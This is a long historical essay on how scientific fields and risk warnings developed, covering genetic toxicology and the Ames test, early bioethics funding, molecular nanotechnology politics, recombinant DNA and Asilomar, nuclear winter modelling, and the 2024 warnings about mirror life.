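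Scientists who took part usually attribute the field's rise to accumulating facts, better techniques, Hollaender's leadership and general concern about the environment. Frickel considers this explanation seriously incomplete. Chemical mutagens had been known for almost thirty years without any such field appearing, and he argues that creating one took a deliberate campaign among scientists. The jump in his counts came a year before the first Earth Day in April 1970, which supports him on timing. But the counts can't entirely rule out the other explanation, because public worry about chemicals had been growing since Carson's book, and Congress passed a series of environmental laws just as the society needed customers.

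### A different argument for each audience

The organisers had to interest people outside genetics, so they told cancer researchers and toxicologists that studying mutation would help solve their own problems. Marvin Legator, one of the most active organisers, pointed out that aflatoxin, a poison made by a mould, causes mutations, cancer and birth defects. Anyone studying cancer or birth defects therefore had a reason to read geneticists' work.

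They also adapted their argument to their audience. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson wrote that mutation researchers were already better placed than cancer researchers to run useful tests, because they understood the molecular basis of mutation. Hollaender told radiation biologists that scientists knew as little about mutations caused by chemicals as they had known about radiation in 1930. These statements are compatible, since Meselson was describing the mechanism and Hollaender the data. Meselson's suited an audience that was ready to start, while Hollaender's suited one that needed a reason to join.

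The organisers disagreed about whether to weigh genetic harm against the benefits of technology. James Neel told a National Academy of Sciences symposium that society might have to accept some increase in mutations in return for its technology, provided it knew the extent of the harm. Samuel Epstein told the staff of a German toxicology laboratory that weighing harms against benefits was probably inappropriate for genetic hazards, because nobody could predict the damage to later generations. Frickel thinks the lack of a shared position helped the movement recruit. It probably also allowed members to work together for years without settling how much risk was acceptable.

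### How the Ames test works

Until the early 1970s, genetic toxicology had few cheap tests. The accepted way to test whether a chemical caused cancer was to expose at least 50 mice to it for a long period and look for tumours. According to Distillations' *The Ames Test* (2024), a podcast from the Science History Institute, such a study could take two years and cost $250,000 in the 1970s. Testing all of the roughly 60,000 chemicals on the market would have cost about $15 billion.

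Bruce Ames, a biochemist, read the ingredients on a packet of potato chips in 1964 and wondered whether any of them was a mutagen. The test he published in 1973, by which time he was at Berkeley, uses bacteria instead of mice:

1. The bacteria are a strain of *Salmonella* with a fault in one of the genes for making histidine, a substance they need in order to grow.
2. A technician spreads millions of them on a plate that contains almost no histidine, and adds the chemical. Most of the bacteria soon stop growing.
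3. If the chemical causes mutations, it will happen to repair the faulty gene in a few of the bacteria. Each of these can make histidine again, and within about two days it grows into a colony that is visible to the naked eye.
4. The technician counts the colonies and compares them with a plate that had no chemical, because a few bacteria always recover by chance.

Suppose 25 colonies grow on the untreated plate. If 28 grow on the treated one, there is no sign of a mutagen. If 300 grow, and the number rises with the dose, the chemical is almost certainly a mutagen in these bacteria. Some substances become harmful only after the liver has processed them, so technicians usually also run the test with rat liver extract.

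Using bacteria to identify chemicals that may cause cancer in humans rests on two assumptions. Ames believed that a chemical that causes no mutations is unlikely to cause cancer, and that mutation in a microbe is a fair guide to mutation in human cells. A positive result is therefore a reason to test a chemical further, not proof that it causes cancer in people.

Ames never patented the test and gave his bacteria to anyone who asked, including tobacco and chemical companies. By 1976 more than 60 major companies were using it. The test's most famous success was with Tris, a flame retardant that made up 5 to 10 per cent of the weight of American children's pyjamas. Arlene Blum, a biochemist who worked on Tris with Ames, found it was among the strongest mutagens they had seen, and detected its breakdown products in the urine of a child who had worn the pyjamas. Distillations reports that the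 Consumer Product Safety Commission banned Tris from children's pyjamas in 1977, three months after Blum's article appeared in *Science*.

### From the gene pool to cancer

Crow had worried about people not yet born, but Tris alarmed parents because it might give their own children cancer. *Chemical consequences*, Allen's (2005) review of Frickel's book, describes the same shift across the whole field, as symposia and official testimony about the gene pool gradually became less frequent and cancer became the stronger concern.

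There were good practical reasons for this. The slow decline that Crow feared would take generations to appear and even then would probably be imperceptible, whereas a suspected cause of cancer can be checked in mice within two years. Congress was also losing interest in basic research and wanted direct health benefits, as in President Nixon's "war on cancer". This narrowing was fairly mild, because the researchers were still looking for mutations. But they had mostly moved from studying heritable mutations in eggs and sperm to studying mutations in the rest of the body, which cannot pass to children.

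The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 included mutation in the testing requirements for newly manufactured chemicals. Frickel writes that this created a formal market for genetic toxicology's knowledge. By 2005, according to Allen, the Food and Drug Administration routinely required tests for mutation before approving a drug, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used them to judge pesticides.

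Ames came to doubt how much the results meant for regulation. Other scientists tried his test on food and found mutagens in edible plants, which make their own chemical defences against insects. By the 1980s he was arguing that people ate about 10,000 times more natural pesticides than man-made ones, and that tiny doses of synthetic chemicals were probably harmless. Environmental groups were dismayed, and chemical industry spokesmen quoted him at length. His change of mind did not discredit the test, because it had only ever shown whether a substance could cause mutations. The test does not measure how many people will fall ill at the doses they are exposed to, and a government can adopt it without knowing that number.

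Genetic toxicology may have declined as a separate field because of its own success. A scientist interviewed for an oral history at NIH recalled that one of its institutes had a branch for the subject in the early 1980s, and that the branch no longer existed. The scientist said this was because genetic toxicology had found its way "into the fabric of toxicology".

### What bioethics cost

Genetic toxicology used federal laboratories that already had buildings and staff, so its cost is hard to isolate. The cost of building bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine, is clearer. Luke Muehlhauser wrote *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that was considering building up research on AI risk. He estimates that $10 million to $20 million of early funding, from the late 1960s through the 1970s, probably played a major role in completely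 changing medical ethics. Funders spent the money in fairly obvious ways. The Rockefeller Foundation helped start the Hastings Center, which published the leading journal, and the Kennedy Foundation paid for an institute that had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years.

The price was low partly because doctors had left medical ethics alone. Muehlhauser relies on the historian Robert Baker, who describes how the American Medical Association had, since 1903, let each physician interpret its ethical principles for himself. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. When heart transplants and research scandals forced judges and officials to look for experts, they turned to a mixed group of theologians, philosophers and lawyers who had been working on these questions full-time. By 1984, 84 per cent of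 medical schools required a course, and bioethicists had written the textbook available to them.

Europe had the same transplants and ethical dilemmas as the United States, but its medical societies had kept their authority over ethics. According to Baker, European bioethicists remained second-tier experts and had no major part when the Dutch medical association negotiated the rules on euthanasia with the authorities. This comparison makes it doubtful that $20 million would establish a field regardless of where it was spent. Muehlhauser thinks American bioethics would have grown much more slowly without its early donors, but he also says the donors got lucky.

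Crow and Hollaender had also found a gap of this kind, since toxicologists were not testing for mutations and geneticists had not thought it was their job. The founders of molecular nanotechnology found no such gap because their claims were about chemistry, a field that already had many researchers.

### Drexler's assemblers

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, proposed that people could build machines a few billionths of a metre across to build molecules piece by piece. He published the idea in a scientific journal in 1981, but became famous for *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book for general readers. His "assemblers" would be able to build almost anything that the laws of nature allow, including more assemblers. This made them promising but also dangerous, because machines that copied themselves in the open might multiply until they had consumed the living world. Drexler published a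 detailed technical book, *Nanosystems*, in 1992.

In January 2000 President Clinton announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative. Lane and Kalil, who had both campaigned for it in the White House, describe its origins in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2005). They promised advances such as storing the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube, and met very little opposition. The exception was Bill Joy, a founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who warned in *Wired* magazine in April 2000 that nanotechnology might let small groups, or even an accident, destroy the biosphere. Lane and Kalil write that most scientists rejected his scenarios, including self-replicating assemblers, but accept that he was right to raise unintended consequences.

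The people running a new billion-dollar programme now had a practical reason to dissociate themselves from assemblers. Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, was the most prominent of them to attack the idea. In *Scientific American* in 2001 he argued that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, but that there would be no room for so many and the atoms would stick to them.

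Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold a reactive molecule and press it against the right spot, and living cells already contain a similar machine, the ribosome, which builds proteins from smaller parts. Smalley replied in an exchange published in December 2003 that the cell's machinery works in water, where nobody can make steel or a silicon chip. He also accused Drexler of frightening children with stories about self-replicating machines.

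Smalley's first objection may not have applied to what Drexler proposed, but Drexler could support his proposal only with calculations and an analogy with biology. Smalley's remark about children had no bearing on whether assemblers would work, but it suggests that he objected to the public alarm as well as the chemistry.

### The 2003 act

Congress was writing a nanotechnology law at the time. The House passed it by 405 votes to 19, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, and President Bush signed it in December 2003. An earlier House version had called for a study of molecular manufacturing, and its wording included "self-replication". The final text, the U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), instead required the National Academies to study the feasibility of "molecular self-assembly".

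This was a different subject. In self-assembly, molecules fall into a pattern without any machine to place them, as water does when it freezes, and this was already known to be possible. When a journalist asked about the change, Mark Modzelewski, whose NanoBusiness Alliance had lobbied for the bill, agreed that "we already know what the bill asks for is possible", and said that neither legitimate scientists nor, in the end, Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". The Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* reproduces his answer. The institute promotes molecular nanotechnology, but it is quoting an opponent, so the answer is good evidence that the wording was changed deliberately.

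The motive for the exclusion is less certain. Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology*, accuses a coalition of researchers of stretching the word to cover anything very small, then excluding his idea because they feared that public concern about its dangers would interfere with their funding. Modzelewski said the idea was excluded because it was bad science. Either or both could be true. An editorial in The New Atlantis (2005) argued that Congress had clearly wanted some of the money to go to molecular manufacturing, and quoted members who spoke of building things "atom by atom". But politicians talked that way about every kind of nanotechnology, so it is hard to know what they thought they were funding.

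The drafters were also inconsistent. Congress had dropped the question of whether anybody could build self-replicating machines, but a separate clause of the same act asked for a study of responsible development. Its list of topics began with such machines and their release into natural environments.

### How nanotechnology risk came to mean particles

While the argument about assemblers went on, companies were selling sunscreen, cosmetics and stain-resistant trousers that contained very small particles. Substances can behave differently at that size, so a material that is safe in lumps may be harmful as a fine dust. The EPA began funding research on where manufactured particles go in the environment, and the National Toxicology Program began testing carbon nanotubes and titanium dioxide. Insurers said they did not want to have to pay for any harm. At least one campaigning group also turned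 to particles, calling for a moratorium on products with synthetic nanoparticles.

Officials could give research on nanoparticle toxicity to existing agencies. A toxicologist can expose rats to nanotubes at several doses and examine their lungs, but cannot run such a study on a machine that does not exist. The danger from particles was also more urgent, because workers were already handling them. Still, the concern about nanotechnology was narrowed further than the one in genetic toxicology, where the tests measured at least part of what Crow had feared. Research on nanotube toxicity gives no information about whether assemblers could escape and multiply.

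Even the narrower research received little of the money. Lane and Kalil complained in 2005 that the EPA's work on health and environmental effects got less than 1 per cent of the programme's budget. The latest figures are in the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026), where the line for "responsible development" includes safety research.

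| Fiscal year | Whole programme ($ million) | Responsible development ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, actual | 2,248.3 | 53.9 | 2.4% |
| 2025, estimated | 2,122.4 | 49.1 | 2.3% |
| 2026, proposed | 1,449.1 | 15.5 | 1.1% |

The president's proposal for 2026 would cut the whole nanotechnology programme by about a third and its line for safety research by about two-thirds. The federal institute for workplace safety would get no nanotechnology funding, down from $8 million in 2025. Nanotechnology safety had most of the signs of established research, including a legal mandate, a working group of sixteen agencies and a budget line that was renewed every year, but these did not stop an administration that wanted to save money from proposing the cuts.

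### The 2006 review

The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) quickly answered the question in the act. It found that self-assembly was certainly feasible for making materials, and also for simple devices such as medical sensors.

Simple self-assembly is error-prone for complicated objects because it has no way of correcting mistakes. If each part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going into the wrong place, an object with 1,000 parts will come out perfect about 90 per cent of the time (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90). With 100,000 parts, the chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. Manufacturers and living cells avoid this problem by removing faulty pieces at each stage, but that requires more than self-assembly.

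The committee therefore also examined molecular manufacturing, although the act did not require this. It noted that Drexler's technical arguments used accepted scientific knowledge, and it did not conclude that his machines were impossible. It compared his arguments to the work of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who wrote about space rockets in 1903. On Smalley's point about water, it cited experiments in which biological molecules worked in conditions very different from those in a living cell.

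But the committee could not say that the machines would work, either. Nobody had demonstrated many of the key steps, and the tools to build the parts did not exist. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it. The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict such a system's speed, error rate or efficiency, and it recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

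### Did publicity hold nanotechnology back?

Muehlhauser compared molecular nanotechnology with cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future doctors will revive them. Cryonics began in the 1960s, and by 2017 its practitioners had preserved only about 250 people. He noticed that advocates in both fields had appealed to the general public before doing much technical work, and been dismissive of the nearest established science. Scientists in those established fields then did boundary work to keep them out. Chemists resented the attention nanotechnology received, and some wrongly suspected it had brought in a lot of money.

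Cryobiologists, who study the effects of cold on living tissue, went further. By one account, they called cryonicists frauds until they were threatened with a lawsuit, changed their societies' rules to keep cryonicists out, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. A cryonicist wrote this account, and Muehlhauser warns that it may be biased.

He offers all this as a possibility. He writes that the slow growth of both fields may be "entirely explained by the questionable feasibility of their foundational claims", and he is very uncertain whether the publicity or the scorn made much difference. He also studied these two cases less thoroughly than bioethics, and his account has some errors, such as dating the nanotechnology initiative to President Bush in 2003, when Clinton had launched it in 2000.

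Genetic toxicology is a useful check on his suggestion because its founders did some of the same things. They wrote newspaper columns and testified in the Senate about a threat to the human species two years before Ames published his test. They could also be rude about people in neighbouring fields. Legator wrote that toxicologists had concerned themselves with genetic problems "for far too long" without the expertise of geneticists. Bioethicists also annoyed many doctors, but they still came to teach medical students.

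None of this stopped either field. In genetic toxicology, the alarming claims rested on almost thirty years of laboratory work, and no competent geneticist doubted that chemicals could cause mutations. After his criticism, Legator called for the two groups to work together, and the geneticists had tests to offer. Drexler could offer chemists a distant goal, but no experiment they could run right away.

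The order of events also supports the suggestion that publicity held the field back less than it first appears to. Drexler published a journal article five years before his popular book, so he did address his colleagues first. He lacked experimental results, and in 1986 publicity could hardly have been the reason. The causation may partly run the other way. People whose claims cannot yet be tested have little to present at a scientific conference, so they are more likely to write for the public. If so, publicity and slow growth would go together even if publicity did no harm.

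The doubtful central claims are therefore a better explanation than hostility, though two failures and two successes are far too few to settle the question. Hostility helped change the wording of a federal law, but the committee still examined molecular manufacturing and recommended experiments. Whether hostility also kept money from those experiments is still disputed. Drexler and his supporters blamed the politics of federal funding. *Is a Lack of Government Funding Holding Back Molecular Nanotechnology?*, an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, was sceptical, noting that Philip Moriarty, a physicist in Britain, had obtained money for experiments of this kind while leading advocates went on publishing long theoretical calculations. One grant does not prove that others could have had the same, but it shows that a scientist proposing a specific experiment could get a hearing.

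## Warning colleagues first or the public first: recombinant DNA, nuclear winter and mirror life

Drexler had no experiments to show his colleagues or the public. Scientists with better evidence of a danger still have to decide whom to tell first. If they start with colleagues, those colleagues can catch errors before anybody panics, but the people at risk may not hear about the danger until the experts have settled the matter. Politicians may act sooner if the public hears first, but other scientists may resent learning about it from a magazine.

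When molecular biologists began to worry about recombinant DNA in the 1970s, they told their colleagues first. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan described nuclear winter in a Sunday magazine before the scientific paper came out. The specialists who warned about mirror life in 2024 discussed the risk privately and then published everything at once.

### The letters of 1973 and 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting a piece of DNA from one organism and joining it to the DNA of another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. In 1971 Robert Pollack, who worked on tumour viruses at another laboratory, telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria might escape and infect people. Berg consulted other scientists and put the experiment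 off.

By the summer of 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had found a much easier method of recombining DNA, which any competent laboratory could copy. Boyer described it at a conference in New Hampshire. The participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences about the possible hazard and, by a narrower margin, to publish the letter. It appeared in *Science* that September, signed by the meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, and attracted little notice outside biology.

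The Academy turned to Berg for advice. In a second letter, published in July 1974, he and ten colleagues, including Boyer and Cohen, asked scientists everywhere to hold off from two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They could not enforce this pause, but researchers appear to have respected it. The signatories also held a press conference, so the public could read about the danger seven months before the scientists met to decide what to do.

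### Asilomar and the containment levels

About 150 people, nearly all scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. Some, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now thought the pause should end. On the third evening a group of lawyers explained that a laboratory could be liable if its bacteria made somebody ill. The next day a large majority agreed to resume most experiments, with stricter precautions for those judged more hazardous.

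On 23 June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on this principle for the researchers it funded. The guidelines combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory that followed good practice, to P4, a sealed laboratory with airlocks and showers. Biological containment, which the British biologist Sydney Brenner had championed at Asilomar, relied on bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory. EK1 meant the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 meant a strain so weakened that no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the inserted DNA outside the laboratory, and EK3 meant that tests in animals or people had confirmed this.

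| Source of the inserted DNA | Containment required in 1976 |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |
| Mammals other than primates | P3 with EK2 |
| Primates | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |

If a technician spilled a millilitre containing a billion EK2 bacteria, about ten could pass on the new DNA. A researcher using weaker bacteria could therefore work in a less secure room. The guidelines also banned some experiments, such as copying the genes for very potent toxins.

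The drafters set these precise-looking levels before anyone had measured the hazards. They ranked primate DNA highest because they reasoned that it was the most likely to contain viruses that could infect people. This was a sensible guess, and the system's main merit was probably that NIH could change a level once somebody measured the hazard. In the late 1970s NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and found that the bacteria were far less able to infect mice than the virus itself. NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages from the end of the decade, and nobody has traced an illness to the experiments that worried Berg.

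### What the organisers left out

The Asilomar organisers kept the use of recombinant DNA in weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. They had less than four days, and they thought the urgent question was the safety of experiments that people wanted to do the following month. They may well have been right that a meeting on all three subjects would have produced no agreement.

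Asilomar still clearly narrowed the discussion, and the omission of weapons mattered. Weakened bacteria protect against accidents, but a government making a weapon wants its bacteria to survive. The Soviet Union, which sent scientists to Asilomar, was by then building a secret programme that would apply genetic engineering to biological weapons. Discussing weapons at the meeting probably would not have stopped it.

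Critics also objected that the people with the most to gain from the research had decided how much risk their neighbours should bear. Senator Edward Kennedy called the scientists' effort commendable but inadequate, because they alone had imposed and lifted the pause.

Defenders of Asilomar could reply that nobody outside biology knew of the danger until the biologists announced it, which somewhat set back their own work. About a tenth of the people at the meeting were journalists, and NIH held a public hearing before it issued the guidelines. This reply answers a charge of secrecy better than it answers Kennedy's charge, because the journalists at Asilomar could report what the scientists decided but had no part in deciding it.

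### The Cambridge hearings

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Two of its biologists, Ruth Hubbard and George Wald, opposed the plan, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, took up their cause. The city council held its first hearing on the day NIH issued its guidelines. Eminent scientists contradicted each other before a packed hall, and in July the council asked for a pause in P3 and P4 work.

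The council then appointed a review board of residents that included a nurse, an engineer and a businessman who had once been mayor, but no molecular biologist. The board spent more than 100 hours on the subject. In January 1977 it recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some additions, including a city biohazards committee and extra checks on the bacteria. The council made these recommendations law in February.

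The whole process delayed the work by about seven months. Its outcome suggests that scientists had little reason to fear a lay review, since residents with time to study the evidence reached nearly the same conclusion as the experts. The board's task was to judge health and safety, so its decision left out the ethical questions that Asilomar had also omitted, and critics might have hoped for more. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but many biologists lobbied against them and none passed.

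### How soot could cool the Earth

Unlike the biologists, who could stop their own experiments, the scientists who discovered nuclear winter could not stop a nuclear war. Official studies of such a war had concentrated on blast, fallout and damage to the ozone layer. In June 1982 two atmospheric chemists, Paul Crutzen and John Birks, suggested in a Swedish environmental journal that smoke from burning cities and forests might block the sun for weeks. Five American scientists, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan, then calculated how much the surface would cool, according to GAO's *Nuclear Winter* (1986), a review by the auditors of the US Congress. Their paper became known by their initials as TTAPS.

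The mechanism has four steps:

1. Nuclear explosions set cities on fire, and the burning buildings, fuel and plastics produce soot.
2. The largest fires carry soot high into the atmosphere. Sunlight heats the soot, which warms the air around it and makes it rise further.
3. Rain soon removes any soot in the lower atmosphere. The stratosphere has no rain, so soot that gets there can stay for years.
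4. The soot absorbs sunlight, so the ground becomes colder and drier and crops fail, even in countries that took no part in the war.

The amount of soot is crucial. Suppose there are m grams of it above each square metre of ground, and each gram absorbs the light falling on k square metres. The fraction of direct overhead sunlight that gets through is then e^(−km). Assume that k is 5 and that the soot is spread evenly over the northern hemisphere's 255 million square kilometres. Modellers have used 5 million tonnes of soot for a war between India and Pakistan, which makes m about 0.02 and lets 91 per cent of the light through. They have used 150 million tonnes for a war between the United States and Russia, which makes m about 0.59 and lets only 5 per cent through.

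To estimate the soot, a modeller multiplies the fuel in the target areas by the share that burns, the soot produced per tonne burned and the share of that soot that reaches the stratosphere. If each of these four numbers could be half or double the best guess, the highest possible estimate is 256 times the lowest. The errors are unlikely to all go in the same direction, but competent scientists could still easily disagree.

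### The *Parade* article

On 30 October 1983, Sagan's article on nuclear winter appeared in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine with more than 10 million subscribers. A conference on the subject opened in Washington the next day. The TTAPS paper appeared in *Science* on 23 December, almost eight weeks after the article. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* attributes the decision to go to the public first to Sagan's belief that science alone would not convince officials who thought a nuclear war was winnable.

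Before Sagan went public, scientists had reviewed the results at a closed meeting in April, and *Science* had accepted the paper. But most atmospheric scientists could not check the calculations when reporters started asking about them.

Sagan (1983) also made a policy argument alongside the science in *Nuclear Winter*. The world had fewer than 3,000 cities of 100,000 people or more, he wrote, so it had vastly more warheads than deterrence could require. One can accept the climate calculation and reject this conclusion, but *Parade* readers met the two together. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons were delighted. Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate* quotes their national coordinator, Randall Kehler, as saying that the study "cannot be written off as the rhetoric of antinuke activists". He hoped the scientists' respectability would help the campaign. Opponents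 treated the same link between science and campaigning as grounds for suspicion, and Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) described a publicity campaign with a buzzword and a "prophet of doom".

Sagan's fame did help get the paper published. Three of the five scientists worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, whose director feared antagonising the Reagan administration. According to Smithsonian magazine, Sagan contributed little of the science, but he persuaded the director to drop his objections.

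### The first model and its critics

TTAPS calculated that even a war of 100 megatons, a small part of the superpowers' arsenals, could cool the surface by 20 to 40°C if it burned enough cities. GAO lists the main criticisms of the model:

- It averaged conditions over the whole globe.
- It treated the planet as either all land or all ocean, so no heat from the sea could warm the continents.
- It used annual average temperatures, although a war in July would affect crops very differently from one in January.
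- It left out small-scale weather, such as the rain clouds that large fires create, which might wash out part of the smoke.

Most of these simplifications made the cooling look worse. The TTAPS scientists acknowledged the limits of their model and asked for more research.

In December 1984 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found the theory plausible but had no confidence in any particular figure. For a war of 6,500 megatons in summer, it estimated that land in the northern hemisphere might cool by 10 to 25°C for several weeks. (GAO gives this as a drop of 50 to 77°F, apparently because somebody converted the figures as if they were thermometer readings.)

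The Defense Department had requested and paid for that study early in 1983, months before the *Parade* article. Crutzen and Birks had published by then, and the TTAPS results were circulating among specialists. Official research therefore began without a public campaign. Publicity probably played a larger part in Congress's later decisions to hold hearings and order the Pentagon to report on the policy implications. Federal spending on nuclear winter research was about $3.5 million in the 1985 fiscal year and $5.5 million in 1986, which some scientists thought was too little. The White House science office complained that even discussing the policy implications gave the theory more validity than it deserved.

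The Pentagon delivered its report in March 1985. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) recounts that the Pentagon accepted that nuclear war might harm the climate, and argued that this only strengthened the case for preventing war through existing policy. Sagan told a House hearing that he would give the report a D if a graduate student had written it. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, replied that he had heard no science from Sagan, only "a shallow, demagogic policy pronouncement" (*Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study*, Los Angeles Times).

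### What later models found

Better models, which included oceans, seasons and winds, mostly predicted less cooling. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued that the effect would be closer to a nuclear autumn, and that the most apocalyptic conclusions had become very improbable. The original five scientists reviewed the evidence in 1990 in *Climate and Smoke*, and estimated that a full-scale war would most likely cool land in the northern middle latitudes by an average of 10 to 20°C in midsummer. That is milder than their first estimates, but it would still ruin harvests.

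Interest in nuclear winter then faded. Scouras and colleagues, who work at a laboratory that does much of its research for the US military, attribute this mainly to the end of the Cold War, which would have happened whatever Sagan did. They give less weight to impractical policy proposals, unresolved uncertainties and the mixing of science with politics, which is the usual complaint about Sagan.

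In 2007 some of the same scientists studied a new scenario, a war between India and Pakistan. Most later studies of such a war found global effects, but one from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory found negligible ones. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, sees a pattern going back to the 1980s in which scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. This split resembles the one at the 1959 seismology talks, where every scientist's position matched his nationality.

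Ross thinks the weapons laboratories have an interest in doubting nuclear winter, because a country that would freeze itself by attacking cannot credibly threaten to strike first. He also criticises them for not working with civilian scientists. His argument has some force, but civilian researchers have commitments too, and Open Philanthropy has funded much of their recent work. If researchers' conclusions suit their employer or funder, that is a good reason to check the assumptions on both sides, but it doesn't show which side is wrong.

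### Sagan's reputation

The public came to associate nuclear winter with Sagan alone, and their feelings about him affected how they judged it. Edward Teller, who had argued with Pauling about fallout, called Sagan a "propagandizer". In 1984, physicists and astronomers who supported Reagan's plan for missile defence in space founded the George C. Marshall Institute, which pressed the media to give their side more attention. Sagan also gained access that few scientists have. He testified before Congress, Pope John Paul II invited him to discuss nuclear winter, and in 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, mentioned Sagan's influence to Reagan.

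Sagan's worst scientific embarrassment came in 1991, when Iraq was threatening to set fire to Kuwait's oil wells and he warned that the smoke might disrupt farming across much of Asia. The wells burned for months and darkened the Gulf, but little of the smoke rose high enough to spread, and Asia's harvests survived. Sagan later admitted the mistake. Oil wells in a desert are a poor test of burning cities, but the episode showed how much the nuclear winter prediction depends on smoke rising high enough to spread.

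In 1992 members of the National Academy of Sciences voted against admitting Carl Sagan, although two years later the Academy gave him a medal for his services to the public. People often attribute the vote to his advocacy on nuclear winter, but nobody can tell from one career how much that contributed. Harvard had refused him tenure in 1968, long before he wrote about nuclear winter in *Parade*, and many colleagues had resented his television fame since 1980. Experiments on scientists' credibility are therefore useful for studying the effects of advocacy.

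### The Academies' report and the UN panel

Congress asked for a new assessment in the defence act for 2021, and the National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* in 2025. The report sets out four scenarios for future models, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. Many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of warheads, far more than today's arsenals contain. The committee ran no models and did not connect its scenarios to particular outcomes. It concluded that there had been too little modelling and recommended that agencies organise comparisons in which different teams run their models on the same inputs, as climate scientists have done for decades.

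According to Ross, most existing studies find that enough soot at high altitude would cause substantial cooling, but their results conflict on whether the soot would get there. The committee found some of the greatest uncertainty in the earlier stages, about what would burn in a modern city and what the fires would emit. More than forty years of improving climate models have not settled the question because the largest doubts are about the fires.

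The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American weapons laboratories, paid for the National Academies' study. The study's committee wants the same agency to convene experts on scenarios and coordinate better mapping of urban fuel. The agency has the money, the staff and access to secret data, but it would find it much harder to claim independence because the research concerns its own weapons.

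The United Nations is organising a separate study, its first on the effects of nuclear war since 1988. In committee in November 2024, 144 states voted for it, France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against, and the United States abstained, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024). The UN disarmament office's web page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* describes a panel of 21 experts due to report in 2027. Their mandate covers radiation, which the American committee had to leave out. The work was still under way in November 2026, according to *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) from Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons.

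### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Nobody has made one, and biologists do not yet know how. But in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million for research towards mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

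The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* describes how some of the scientists who wanted to make mirror bacteria became less enthusiastic as they discussed the goal with people in other fields. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium that got into a human, an animal or a plant. The natural enemies of bacteria in soil and water might also fail to stop it, and growing unchecked would be enough for it to do harm.

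The group deliberated before it published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and Belkaid, 2024) in *Science* in December 2024, alongside a 299-page technical report. The paper's 38 authors included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, according to Think Global Health, where two of them estimated that mirror bacteria could be possible in 10 to 30 years. The group opposed creating such organisms unless strong new evidence showed that they would be safe, and it did not accept weakened strains as a solution. Asilomar had relied heavily on that kind of biological containment, but for ordinary *E. coli*, which immune systems could have recognised if it leaked.

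Publishing a warning can also give someone the idea of creating the danger. The essay *Biological risk from the mirror world* defends publication by arguing that the world can avoid the danger only if all the relevant people know about it. RAND, an American research organisation, reaches a similar view in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, arguing that secrecy would be impossible to maintain and would make rivals suspicious. It recommends that the United States start by working with other scientific powers, especially China.

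Institutions have responded quickly, mostly with meetings and documents. Some of the authors work with the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which organises discussions of the risk. The Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester have held events, and the fund asked the National Academies for the workshop behind their *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). In 2025 a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells, though its advice does not bind governments. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the scientists who issued the warning do not believe anybody is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

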